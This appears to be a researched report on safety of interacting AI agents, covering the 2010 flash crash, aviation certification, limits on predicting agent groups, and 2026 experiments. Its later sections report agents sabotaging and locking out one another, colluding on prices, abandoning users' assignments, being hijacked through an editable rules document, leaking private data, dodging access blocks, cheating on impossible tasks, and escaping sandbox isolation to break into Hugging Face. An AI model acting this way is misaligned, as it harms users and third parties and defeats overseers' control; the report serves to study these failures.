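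High-frequency traders, whose programs trade very large numbers of contracts but avoid holding many at once, probably bought much of the first batch. By 2:41 they had begun to sell. Over the next few minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts while reducing their holdings by only about 2,000. The fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. At 9% of volume, those 140,000 contracts alone would lead it to sell another 12,600. The price fell by about 3% in four minutes.

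With too few other buyers, the high-frequency traders then passed contracts among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. The price fell another 1.7%, and standing offers to buy shrank to less than 1% of their level that morning.

At 2:45:28, an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that the mechanism is designed to stop a chain of sales from pushing the price outside a set range. During the pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but the exchange carried none out. Prices stabilised when trading resumed and soon rose, even though the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with giving traders time to place the buy orders that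 had been missing. The company is praising its own mechanism, but the regulators' staff also concluded that a pause can be effective.

Pauses had the opposite effect on individual shares. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could assess the situation. This was sensible for each firm, but many stopped at about the same time, and some then withdrew from the market altogether, which left some shares with almost no buyers. Many trades went through at a cent or less, or at as much as $100,000. The exchanges and an industry regulator later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. The exchange's pause had stopped both buying and selling, but the firms' separate pauses removed buyers while other people kept sending orders to sell.

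The crash did not require any program to malfunction. Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini trade during the main trading hours of that day and the three days before, and found that high-frequency traders traded in the same pattern during the collapse as before it. The crash is still an imperfect example of safe parts forming an unsafe whole, because a program that sells $4.1 billion of contracts regardless of price is risky by itself. The same fund had previously made a similar sale partly by hand and partly with programs that also considered price and time. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell then, compared with 20 minutes on 6 May.

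Analysts also dispute the fund's role. Kirilenko and colleagues report that Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund never submitted orders for immediate sale, while two other researchers found that about half its orders were for immediate sale. The regulators based their account partly on an early version of Kirilenko and colleagues' paper, so the paper and the account do not independently confirm each other.

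### Misuse divided among agents

Models that are safe individually can also be unsafe in combination when someone intends harm. A person who divides a harmful task among several models can succeed even if every developer has correctly argued that its own model is unable to cause that harm.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents could also acquire capabilities as a group that no individual agent has and nobody authorised. Testers would have to examine the agents together to find such capabilities, but according to an essay from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), no framework requires or enables AI companies to test how their agents interact with other companies' agents.

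Even if such a framework existed, the number of combinations would be a problem. Twenty models form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and each model may have several versions. An adversary can search for a dangerous combination, even one that would rarely arise by accident.

An attacker who takes control of one agent can also cause harm through agents that remain under their owners' control. SIPRI warns that malicious actors could exploit the connections between agents to spread viruses or disinformation, or to carry out sabotage. In the hospital example, suppose an intruder takes over the supplier's reporting agent and falsely reports a one-day delay. The twenty hospitals' agents then order 400 extra units, which causes a real delay. Only the supplier's agent was compromised. The hospitals' agents all work as designed, and testing how well each one resists intruders would reveal nothing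 wrong.

### Whether aviation shows that composition works

Rushby points out that regulators certify an aircraft as a whole. In 2001 there was no established basis for certifying a piece of aircraft software separately from its use in a particular aircraft. So although airliners contain parts from many suppliers and very rarely crash, their record does not show that safe parts are enough to make a safe whole.

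Little had changed by 2007, when Rushby said in *Compositional Certification* that he knew of no stringent certification regime that endorsed the compositional approach. Because parts interact, assessors looked at the whole system and inside every component. The US Federal Aviation Administration certified only aeroplanes, engines and propellers, though it had some weak mechanisms for giving credit to smaller components. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* likewise explains that authorities approve aircraft software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine.

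Rushby uses Concorde's tyres to explain why. Tyres normally interact with an aircraft by bearing its weight on the runway and giving off heat after the wheels retract. A tyre that disintegrates can also pierce the fuel tanks in the wings, which no description of the normal interface would include. The same tyre might not pose this hazard on a different aircraft, so an assessor has to examine the tyre and the aircraft together.

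Rushby nevertheless thinks that engineers could certify software modules separately under strict conditions. They would need partitioning, in which the underlying computer system prevents a failed module from corrupting another module's memory or blocking its communications. They would also need contracts for abnormal conditions, so that each module responds safely when another fails. For example, the software that controls an engine's thrust reverser may use data from the engine controller, but it must do something safe if the data stop or become corrupt. Finally, engineers would have to rule out a "domino effect", in which one module's failure degrades a second module, whose worse performance degrades the first further. The hospitals' agents produce this effect, since each round of delay causes a longer one.

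Agents built on language models seldom meet these conditions, particularly when they belong to different organisations.

| | Aircraft software modules | Language-model agents from different organisations |
|---|---|---|
| What they exchange | Values with a defined meaning and timing | Free text that can mix facts, requests and instructions |
| Partners | Known before certification | Often unknown, and liable to change without notice |
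| Response to another's failure | Engineers specify it in advance | Often unspecified |
| Who can examine the whole | The manufacturer and the regulator | Usually nobody |

Rushby advises that no component should let another control its progress or its sequence of actions. A hospital's agent that reads free-text messages from the supplier's agent goes against this advice, because a message such as "stock is running out, so reorder now" may change what the hospital's agent does next, whether or not the message is true. Running the two agents on separate computers would not help, because the message arrives through a channel that both the hospitals and the supplier want to keep open.

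Engineers can still put a fixed interface around an agent's actions. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* applies contracts to the record of an agent's tool calls, such as refunds or orders, instead of to its text. A hospital could likewise use conventional software to block any order above the half-day limit, however persuasive the supplier's message. This would make the hospital's own guarantee reliable but would not make the other hospitals follow the limit.

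If the other hospitals rely on their language models to follow the limit, the guarantee is only probabilistic. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that deploying such agents safely requires contracts of this kind. Suppose each of the twenty agents has a 1% chance of reverting to the old rule during a delay. The reserve would run out before the delay ended only if six or more reverted. If their failures are independent, the chance of this is about one in 30 million. But if all twenty run on the same model, a single misleading message from the supplier could make them fail together, and the chance could be as high as 1%. A hospital would need to know what its neighbours' agents were built on to judge which figure was closer to the truth, and the neighbours have no obligation to say.

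## How far the behaviour of many interacting agents can be predicted

A hospital that does not know what its neighbours' agents are built on cannot estimate how likely they are to fail together. People often call groups of agents unpredictable. They can mean that nobody has predicted what the group will do, that nobody could do so with the data and computers available, or that nobody could do so even with perfect measurements and unlimited computing.

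An assessor's response should depend on why the agents' behaviour has not been predicted. If nobody has tried, she should try. If the obstacle is practical, she may need a simpler system or another kind of evidence. If prediction is impossible in principle, the argument for safety cannot rely on a forecast.

In the hypothetical antibiotic shortage, nobody predicted the shortage because each of the twenty assessors had tested only one agent. Someone who considered the agents together could predict it with one line of arithmetic.

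### What "emergent" implies

The shortage was emergent behaviour, meaning that it arose from interaction and could not be found in any single agent. Emergent behaviour in this sense can still be predictable, but some definitions make unpredictability a requirement. Darius and colleagues define it as behaviour that "cannot be deduced or explained" from that of the single components. This is true of the shortage only in the sense that studying each agent alone would not have revealed it, because every agent passed its own test. Someone who knew every agent's rule and how the agents were connected could have worked out the result. Calling a behaviour emergent therefore shows only that people who study the parts separately are likely to miss it.

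Darius and colleagues use Fromm's earlier typology of emergence, which sorts cases by feedback. A mechanical watch has no feedback from the whole to its parts. A system with feedback usually settles if some of the feedback reinforces a change and some counteracts it, but can run away if all of it reinforces the change. The shortage is a runaway case because delays cause extra orders and nothing cancels them. The most extreme category, strong emergence, covers entirely new systems such as life and culture. Darius and colleagues know of no multi-agent system that shows it.

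*Challenges in Safety Mitigation and Assurance of Multi-agent Complex Systems* (Faulkner and Nicholson, 2023) describes complex systems as "intrinsically challenging to model". Whether the difficulty is practical or fundamental depends on its source. The main possible sources are the size of the group of agents, its sensitivity to small errors, its open membership, and the amount of computation required.

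### Size

If each of the twenty hospitals' agents can be in one of ten states, such as different levels of stock, the group has 10²⁰ joint states. A computer checking a million states a second would take about 3 million years to check them all. Each further agent multiplies the number by ten, so a computer a thousand times faster could handle only three more agents in the same time. An agent built on a language model has far more than ten states, since its next action can depend on everything it has read.

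Engineers can often avoid checking every state of the system. If all the agents follow the same rule and share one supplier, only the number of hospitals in each state matters. This symmetry leaves 10,015,005 combinations, which the same computer could check in about ten seconds. Abstraction, or dropping details that do not affect the hazard, can shrink the problem further. For example, the calculation that put the threshold at 11 agents tracked only the supplier's delay.

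Predictions that treat agents as interchangeable can go wrong if the agents differ in ways that matter. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) simulated social networks of 1,000 language-model agents. They told each agent how many of its contacts had shared a post and asked whether it would share it too. Agents with 2 of 10 contacts sharing did so at most 1% of the time, while agents with 20 of 100 contacts sharing did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. The fraction of contacts sharing is the same in both cases, so a prediction based only on that fraction would have missed the difference.

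### Sensitivity

If a forecast error of one part in a million doubles every round, it is as large as the quantity itself after about 20 rounds. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately would extend the forecast by only ten rounds. The largest Lyapunov exponent, λ, describes this growth. A small error grows by a factor of about e^(λt) in *t* rounds, so doubling every round corresponds to λ ≈ 0.69. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026) uses the sign of λ to separate predictable systems, in which λ is negative and errors shrink, from chaotic ones such as the weather.

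A forecast can stay accurate even when the quantity it predicts keeps growing. With twenty ordering agents, the added delay grows by a factor of 1.82 each round, and any error in it grows by the same factor. A 1% error therefore stays at 1%, and the forecast that the reserve will run out is still right. Chaos makes forecasts less accurate because the quantity stays within limits while the error grows until it is as large as the quantity's whole range.

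Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, studied how often chaos arises when players learn from experience. In their model, *p* players repeatedly choose among the same actions. The payoffs are random numbers, drawn once and then fixed. Each player keeps a score *Q* for each action and updates it after every round:

new *Q* = (1 − α) × old *Q* + the payoff the action would have earned

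The player then chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ). A large α means players forget quickly, and a large β means they react strongly to differences in score.

Players who forget quickly settle into a single stable pattern. Those with long memories usually do not. If their interests conflict, their choices mostly become chaotic, while if their interests align, they settle into one of many possible patterns, depending on where they started. When one player's payoffs are unrelated to another's, and each has very many actions to choose from, play settles into a single pattern only if

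α/β > √(e(p − 1))

With payoffs scaled as in the paper, the threshold is 1.6 for two players and 7.2 for twenty. So twenty players would have to forget more than four times as fast as two, relative to how strongly they react, to be as sure of settling. For competing players, Sanders and colleagues conclude that the unstable region grows to cover all parameter settings as the number of players goes to infinity.

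This makes chaos a reasonable worry for large groups of competing agents with long memories, but it does not show that real agents behave this way. Sanders and colleagues could simulate only two to five players, and their claims about larger groups come from theory. Real games are not random, since people design markets and ordering systems partly to keep them stable, and language-model agents don't follow this learning rule. The result still matters for testing because calm periods alternated with turbulent ones in the chaotic games, so an assessor who watched only during a calm period would have underestimated the swings.

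Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, had committees of five language-model agents discuss policy questions for 20 rounds. On their own hardware they removed all randomness, so exact reruns were identical. They then reworded or reformatted the question without changing any facts. Committees given different versions drifted apart in their preferences over the rounds, and the final recommendation often changed. Agents that judged the question once, without discussion, were often less sensitive to the wording, so discussion seems to have amplified the differences that the wording introduced.

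Shimao and colleagues measured growth rates between 0.022 and 0.095 per round in one scenario on commercial services, where even nominally identical runs vary. At the higher rate, differences double about every seven rounds, much more slowly than in the example above, and an error of one in a million would need about 146 rounds to reach full size. Decisions still changed because rewording a question is a far larger disturbance than one part in a million, and a slight preference can decide a vote. The researchers do not claim to have proved chaos. They also found that the differences grew more slowly when agents could look back on fewer earlier arguments, so designers have some control over sensitivity.

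Changing a single token (a word or part of one) can change the final decision in a discussion between AI agents. In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) slightly altered a model's internal state as it chose its next token. The text changed within the next ten tokens in 604 of 5,120 attempts where two tokens were almost tied, but in none of 2,560 attempts where one token was clearly the most likely. They then selected 15 of the changed texts and followed them through the rest of the discussion, and three led to a different final decision. Because these 15 were selected, the result doesn't show how often one token changes a decision. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) describes how rounding errors in ordinary computation can also make a model's output unpredictable without any tampering, although in some conditions they have no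 effect.

Sensitivity to initial conditions is a practical limit on prediction. It shortens the period over which a detailed forecast of one group of agents is useful, and better measurements extend that period only slowly.

### Forecasting the group instead of its members

Insurers can predict roughly how many houses will burn down without predicting which ones. A forecaster might likewise predict how a group of agents will behave without predicting what each agent will do.

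There is good evidence that the behaviour of many interacting agents can be predicted. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) simulated about 10,000 groups, most with 32 language-model agents, which discussed mathematics problems or political statements for eight rounds. They fitted a model, borrowed from the physics of magnets, in which an agent's next opinion depends on its own leaning and the influence of its contacts. They then ran the model on new questions, starting from the agents' initial opinions. Its predictions of how often groups kept, lost or reversed a majority, among other outcomes, were off by an average of about 3 percentage points for mathematics and 5 for politics.

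When El and colleagues reran the same group on the same question, changing only the random choices inside the language model, the runs often ended differently. Their model could predict roughly what share of groups would reverse their majority, but not reliably which ones. That might be useful to a regulator who oversees thousands of groups, but a hospital that belongs to only one would learn little beyond the odds of its group reversing.

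Baumann and Starnini used the behaviour of single agents to predict that of a whole network. For each combination of post, number of contacts and number of sharing contacts, they asked the model 200 times whether it would share. They used the results in a mean-field theory, which replaces each agent's particular neighbours with average ones. The theory predicted how far posts spread in the full simulations, including the share of initial posters needed to set off a large cascade. The prediction failed when they ignored how many contacts each agent had. Their agents had no memory of earlier decisions, and memory was one of the features that made play unstable in the games of Sanders and colleagues. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) uses a similar theory to explain why large populations of agents reached deterministic outcomes.

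Even aggregate outcomes are harder to predict when agents copy one another. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked agents to recommend songs from a list of 48, using 13 different language models. When agents chose independently, each song's share of the recommendations was nearly the same in two separate groups of 720. When agents could see how often earlier agents had recommended each song, parallel groups built on the same model ended up with different favourites, so a song's popularity was hard to predict before the first agents had chosen. In 12 of the 13 models, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did, and this was true of all 13 when the list was also sorted by popularity.

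Knowing individual agents better may not help either. Itkin (2026), in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, points out that a forecasting model has to build each round on its own earlier predictions, so its errors can spread through the group. He uses a standard result to limit the damage:

error in the group forecast ≤ R × √(D/2)

Here *R* is the range of the group quantity, and *D* measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, added up over all agents and rounds. Suppose a model gives each of twenty agents a 50% chance of ordering extra stock in each of twenty rounds, and the true chance is 52%. If the agents choose independently within each round, *D* is 0.32, and the forecast probability of a shortage could be wrong by up to 40 percentage points. The real error might be far smaller, but the formula does not guarantee this, so Itkin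 recommends checking forecasts against the behaviour of whole groups.

### Computation

Some problems take too much calculation to solve even when all the facts are available. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) considers a team of agents that share a goal but each see only part of the situation. A policy tells an agent what to do after every possible sequence of observations. The problem is to decide whether any set of policies would achieve a given average score within a given number of steps.

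The number of policies grows extremely fast with the number of days. Suppose two hospitals' agents each learn every day whether a delivery is late, and then choose between a small order and a large one. Over three days, an agent can face 14 histories, so it has 2¹⁴, or 16,384, possible policies, and there are about 268 million pairs of policies for the two agents. Over five days, there are 62 histories and about 2 × 10³⁷ pairs.

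Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that no method can avoid this kind of growth in every case. With two or more agents, the problem is complete for nondeterministic exponential time (NEXP), meaning it is as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) notes that solving it may in practice take doubly exponential time, the same kind of growth as in the number of policies above. If there is only one agent and it sees everything, a computer can solve the problem in polynomial time, which grows far more slowly.

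The proof shows why separate information makes planning hard. The environment picks two squares on an enormous grid and shows one to each agent. Neither agent knows which square the other has seen. Each names a tile for its square, and the team loses if the two tiles break the rules for neighbouring squares. The agents can guarantee that they never lose only if their policies contain a correct tiling of the whole grid, so finding the policies is as hard as finding the tiling.

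This result concerns choosing the best policies for agents, but an assessor usually wants to know what agents with existing policies will do, and she can often simulate them. It is also a worst-case result. Some instances are extremely hard, but one line of algebra was enough to find the half-day ordering rule, which is safe though perhaps not the best.

If the number of steps is unlimited, the problem becomes undecidable, so no algorithm can solve it in every case. Interaction does not cause this theoretical limit, which already applies to a single agent with an incomplete view. This result, too, concerns planning rather than forecasting.

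### Openness

The obstacles described so far would remain even with a full description of the group, but often nobody has one. For example, an assessor who examines a hospital's agent in March cannot test the agent that the supplier will install in June. Unlimited computing power would not help, because the supplier may not have chosen that agent yet.

*Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation* (2026) calls a related problem "interaction uncertainty". The outcome depends on other parties' agents, which act strategically and adapt to one another, and no single agent sees or controls the whole system. Such agents might also react to a published forecast, like the attacker Brown and Cox imagine, who avoids the attacks that experts rank as most likely.

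A forecast can fail when circumstances change, even if the agents stay the same. In Baumann and Starnini's study, when one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it 82% of the time if it was about gun rights, but at most 23% of the time if it was any of three other political posts. On one sparse network, only the gun-rights post could jump from a few initial posters to most of the population. Someone who had measured only how often agents shared the other three posts would not have expected this.

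Safety cases deal with change by limiting their claims. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a safety case that allows for a year of expected improvements to the model and requires a new safety case once improvements exceed that allowance. A developer can apply this rule to its own model, but a hospital would struggle to apply it to other organisations' agents, since nobody has to tell the hospital when those agents change.

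Of the four obstacles, openness comes closest to making forecasts impossible in principle, but the limit applies only to a particular person at a particular time. Someone who knew every agent in June could then make the forecast that nobody could make in March.

### Testing the whole group

If forecasting is too hard, an assessor can run the whole group of agents many times and count the failures. If each run has a chance *q* of failing, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − q)ⁿ, or about e^(−qn). This falls to 5% when *qn* is about 3, so after *n* runs without a failure, the assessor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that it is below 1 in 100,000, she needs 300,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, she needs about 474,000 runs in total.

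Each run simulates the whole group, so 300,000 runs with twenty agents mean 6 million agent-runs. If each run takes an hour, doing a thousand at once would take less than two weeks in total. This is feasible for a rich company, but stricter targets soon make testing infeasible. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is unacceptable. Showing by tests alone that the risk is below this level would take about 30 million simulated years without such an event.

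Making runs independent is harder than doing many of them. Each of Hashemi and colleagues' groups of 720 agents counts as one run, because the agents influenced one another. Shimao and colleagues' committee is deterministic, so any number of exact reruns would also count as one run. The assessor therefore has to vary whatever will vary in use, including wording, timing and the order in which agents act.

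She also has to vary the agents. If each of the twenty hospitals might use any of five models, there are 10,626 possible mixtures, even if it doesn't matter which hospital uses which model. Testing every mixture to the same standard would take about 3.2 billion runs. She could instead choose mixtures at random and bound the average failure rate, but a low average could hide one mixture that fails often. If she leaves out a model that somebody later adopts, the 3/*n* rule gives no bound on the failure rate of mixtures that include it.

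### Bounds instead of forecasts

Safety engineers often need only a bound. A lift designer works out how much weight the lift can carry and makes sure that it will not move with more, without forecasting who will ride in it.

The half-day ordering rule provides such a bound. Under the assumptions of the ordering calculation, it limits the delay in all 10²⁰ joint states, without anyone having to search them or find the best possible policies. Small errors cannot push the delay past the limit. The bound also covers agents not yet built, provided they follow the rule, which someone still has to enforce.

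A bound on agents' behaviour can fail if the model behind it is wrong. In classical models of how opinions spread, people move towards a weighted average of their own and their neighbours' views, so no opinion can leave the group's initial range. If three agents first proposed doses of 4, 5 and 6 milligrams, these models would guarantee a final dose between 4 and 6. But some families of language models break this bound, according to *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026). Conventional software that blocks any dose above 6 milligrams would be safer than relying on the bound, because it does not depend on how the agents form their opinions.

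Engineers also have to know what to limit, so they cannot set a limit for a hazard that nobody has thought of. Doses and orders are easy to count, but it is much harder to set a numerical limit on how misleading a message may be.

### What survives

The behaviour of a closed group of agents can be predicted in principle, at least in terms of probabilities, if someone knows the group's members and rules. Randomness inside the models may rule out certainty about a single run, but an assessor can still estimate how likely different outcomes are. Size and computational hardness are obstacles to exhaustive checks and perfect plans, which safety seldom requires.

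Assessors can predict some group behaviour, but they cannot reliably say which way a particular group will go when its agents copy one another or when it is close to a tipping point. They also cannot establish very low failure rates by testing alone, or test agents that do not exist yet. In the hospital example, an assessor could predict that the original ordering rule would cause a shortage and calculate a limit to prevent it, but she could not say how the group would behave after the supplier replaced its agent with one she had never seen.

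An organisation that blames an accident on emergent behaviour should therefore have to explain which obstacle prevented it from foreseeing the harm.

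## What interacting AI agents have done in experiments and in use

In 2026, researchers and AI companies described groups of agents that sabotaged one another's work, fixed prices, jammed a queue and broke into another company's computers. These behaviours have different causes, though any of them could be mistaken for emergent behaviour. An interaction effect arises when each agent's actions change what the others do. A single-agent fault is one an agent would show on its own, though it can do more damage when many copies repeat it. A configuration error is a mistake by the people who set the agents up, such as contradictory instructions or excessive permissions.

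An assessor can often tell whether a harm came from an agent, the interaction between agents, or their configuration by changing one thing at a time. If a lone agent causes the harm in the same environment, the agent itself is the cause. If the harm appears only when several agents run together, their interaction is the more likely cause. If correcting the instructions or permissions stops the harm without any change to the agents, the configuration contributed. An incident can have several causes, and fixing one may not fix the others.

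### How working together hinders and helps

The clearest interaction effect comes from an experiment that included a single agent for comparison. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four Claude agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option. Individual agents also knew facts that should have decided the choice in favour of the right one, so a group could choose correctly only if its members volunteered those facts and the others took them seriously.

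In groups built on the Mythos 5 model, a majority of agents chose the better option in about 85% of episodes, compared with only 17–36% for groups built on the other models. Four agents who each tossed a coin would succeed 31% of the time if ties count as failures, so most of the models did about as badly as guessing, or worse. Anthropic ran 400 episodes per model, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Each group as a whole had all the information it needed, and a single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time, so a test of one agent would have missed the problem.

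Agents that build something together can also obstruct one another's work. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours creating a text-based fantasy game, with each agent proposing changes to a shared codebase. As the groups grew, a smaller share of the proposals made it into the final version. The drop was steepest for two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, their agents made 876 and 980 proposals respectively but completed few of them, often because the proposals conflicted. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts by working on separate files. Only Sonnet 5's agents worked on the same files and still got most of their changes accepted. All the games were bad, which Anthropic attributes partly to the models' poor taste, a problem that a single agent would also have had.

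Agents can also achieve more by working together, which matters for inability arguments that rely on tests of one agent. Anthropic gave 45 Mythos Preview agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working independently found 21 using 6.5 million. Much of the group's apparent advantage came from searching longer and more widely. It found about 9.9 flaws per million tokens, compared with 3.2 for the independent agents, but roughly half of its finds were outside the parts of the code that the independent agents were told to search. Excluding those finds, the group's rate was about 4.9, which Anthropic considers comparable to the independent agents' rate.

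### Conflict and collusion

Contradictory instructions can start a conflict between agents that gets worse as they interact. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite a program on a shared server, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. With every model it tested, the agents soon treated one another as saboteurs and retaliated. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that kept shutting down rival programs, and disguised harmful code as another agent's work.

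Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model, all with the same configuration error. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce that all three agents accepted, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled. So a better model can limit the damage from bad instructions. But the 98% figure leaves out some of the harm, because in some episodes one Mythos agent locked the others out before the truce.

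A truce may also not be what the users wanted. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which version of the program performed best, and the losers abandoned their assignments, a decision that belonged to the users. In one episode, the agent working in the language Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust.

Agents can also cooperate when they should compete. In another experiment, Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a simulated market where each paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. Competition should push prices down towards cost in such a market. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Testing a single seller could not have revealed this collusion.

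According to Anthropic, removing the private channel did not solve the problem, because the agents then used the public listings to match prices to the penny. This second result is less conclusive, since honest competitors selling identical goods also tend to charge the same price. The important figure is how far the price stood above cost, which Anthropic does not give.

### How agents influence one another

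An agent may follow the rules among copies of itself and break them in other company. Emergence, an American company that builds agent systems for businesses, created five simulated worlds with ten agents each and ran them for 15 days. Four of the worlds used a single model throughout, and the fifth mixed several. Every world had the same rules, which banned theft, violence, arson and deception. Verdict, a business technology news site, reported the following results:

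| Model | What happened |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No recorded violence |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 criminal events; all ten agents dead within four days |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 111 arsons and 507 physical conflicts |
| GPT-5-mini | No functioning society |
| Mixed | Claude agents committed theft and intimidation |

If the last result is reliable, even a test of ten Claude agents together would have missed the problem. An assessor would have had to include agents that behave differently, though not necessarily a whole society of them. For example, she could place one Claude agent among agents scripted to steal and see whether it starts to steal too.

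Researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the result. Verdict describes one world for each set-up and mentions no repeat runs. Each world counts as one run, as each of Hashemi and colleagues' groups did. A second all-Claude world might have included thefts, and then the presence of other models would not explain the thefts in the mixed world. Emergence also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Its chief executive argues that safeguards within models are not enough and calls for a separate safety layer based on mathematical proof.

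Some evidence of influence comes from *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a study of six agents that could send emails from real accounts, run commands on their own virtual machines and post on a chat server. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers interacted with them over two weeks, and many tried to make them misbehave. The study describes eleven cases in which something went wrong or revealed how the agents behaved, and five in which an attempt to cause trouble failed.

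In one case, a researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to adopt rules stored in a document that the researcher could edit. After the researcher added new rules, Ash tried to get other agents to shut down, and it removed people from the chat server. It also sent the document to another agent without being asked. Testing Ash alone could have revealed that outsiders could control it this way, but not that it would pass the compromised rules to another agent.

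In another case, the influence was helpful. A researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira agreed. When they later discussed the request, Doug warned that it fitted a pattern of manipulation, and Mira adopted the more cautious policy. Testing each agent alone would have shown that Mira was too trusting, but not that Doug would correct Mira.

Agreement between agents can also create false confidence. A researcher emailed the agents Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's chat account. Both rightly disbelieved the email, but they checked it by asking the chat account that had supposedly been stolen, and each then took the other's agreement as support. If the story had been true, both would probably have been wrong, because their seemingly independent judgments relied on the same account.

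An apparent interaction effect can have a human cause. In one case, a person had been prompting two agents every few messages, but Shapira and colleagues at first thought the agents were stuck in an endless conversation, and the owner shut one of them down. The researchers then produced a loop on purpose by telling two agents to keep replying to each other, without telling them when to stop. The agents followed this instruction for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, far fewer than the 27 million used in Anthropic's search for security flaws.

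### One behaviour in many copies

Copies of a model often make the same choice. When 30 of Anthropic's agents started building a game at the same time, 18 gave their version of the code the same name. A tester could predict such clashes by running one agent repeatedly and counting how often it chose each name.

Because of this tendency, the hypothetical hospitals' ordering agents might not fail independently if they all ran on the same model. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents repeatedly played a game in which each could gain by betraying the others, but all did worse if everyone betrayed. The agents settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which reduced their rewards.

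Agents that all behave the same way can overload a shared resource. Anthropic asked agents to run jobs on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that each requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

A single-agent test might have revealed the high request rate but not the jam. An engineer could have multiplied that rate by the number of agents and compared the result with the system's capacity. But if competition made the agents send requests more often, a lone agent's rate would have been misleadingly low, and interaction would also be part of the cause of the jam.

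Physical systems can have the same problem. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many of Waymo's robotaxis used the same remote help service. A simple calculation with invented numbers, not Waymo's, shows how such a service can run out of capacity.

Suppose 500 cars share five remote helpers, each request takes two minutes, and a car normally asks for help once every ten hours. The helpers receive 50 requests an hour and can handle 150. Then the traffic lights go out, and each moving car needs help every half hour. The helpers can now keep only about 75 cars moving, since those cars alone generate 150 requests an hour. At any time, about 420 of the other cars are waiting for help, and each waits nearly three hours.

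Each car in this example acts sensibly by asking for help when it is unsure. A test of one car at a dark traffic light would record a two-minute delay. Testers would notice the hazard only if they considered how many cars might need help at once, and they could not learn that number from failures during ordinary operation, which rarely coincide.

Other faults are serious even when no second agent is involved. One of Shapira and colleagues' agents gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. Another refused to reveal a social security number but disclosed it when the stranger asked for the whole email containing it. A hospital that bought such an agent would need to fix these faults before worrying about how it behaved in a group.

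### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents built on two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could attack software, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. It invited METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate with Redwood Research.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets in Hugging Face's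 live systems and downloaded four private collections of code.

The agents in the evaluation were assumed to be isolated from one another. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them in separate sandboxes (closed-off computing environments). But the sandboxes got software from a shared service that did not keep its users apart, so agents could notice one another's activity and leave messages. OpenAI says it designed its controls to address risks such as unauthorised outbound traffic, prohibited destinations and poor visibility into what a model did on the network, but it does not mention communication between agents among those risks. The controls mainly covered the boundary with the outside world, and isolation between agents depended on the shared service, which was built for another purpose.

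The agents also often looked for ways to cheat when their tasks were impossible, a fault that testing a single agent could have revealed. In the evaluation, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through a particular flaw, but its developers estimate that this is impossible for 30–40% of the programs. A lone agent had behaved similarly in training on 8 May, when it could not reach the files it needed for a spreadsheet and tried to get around the block on internet access.

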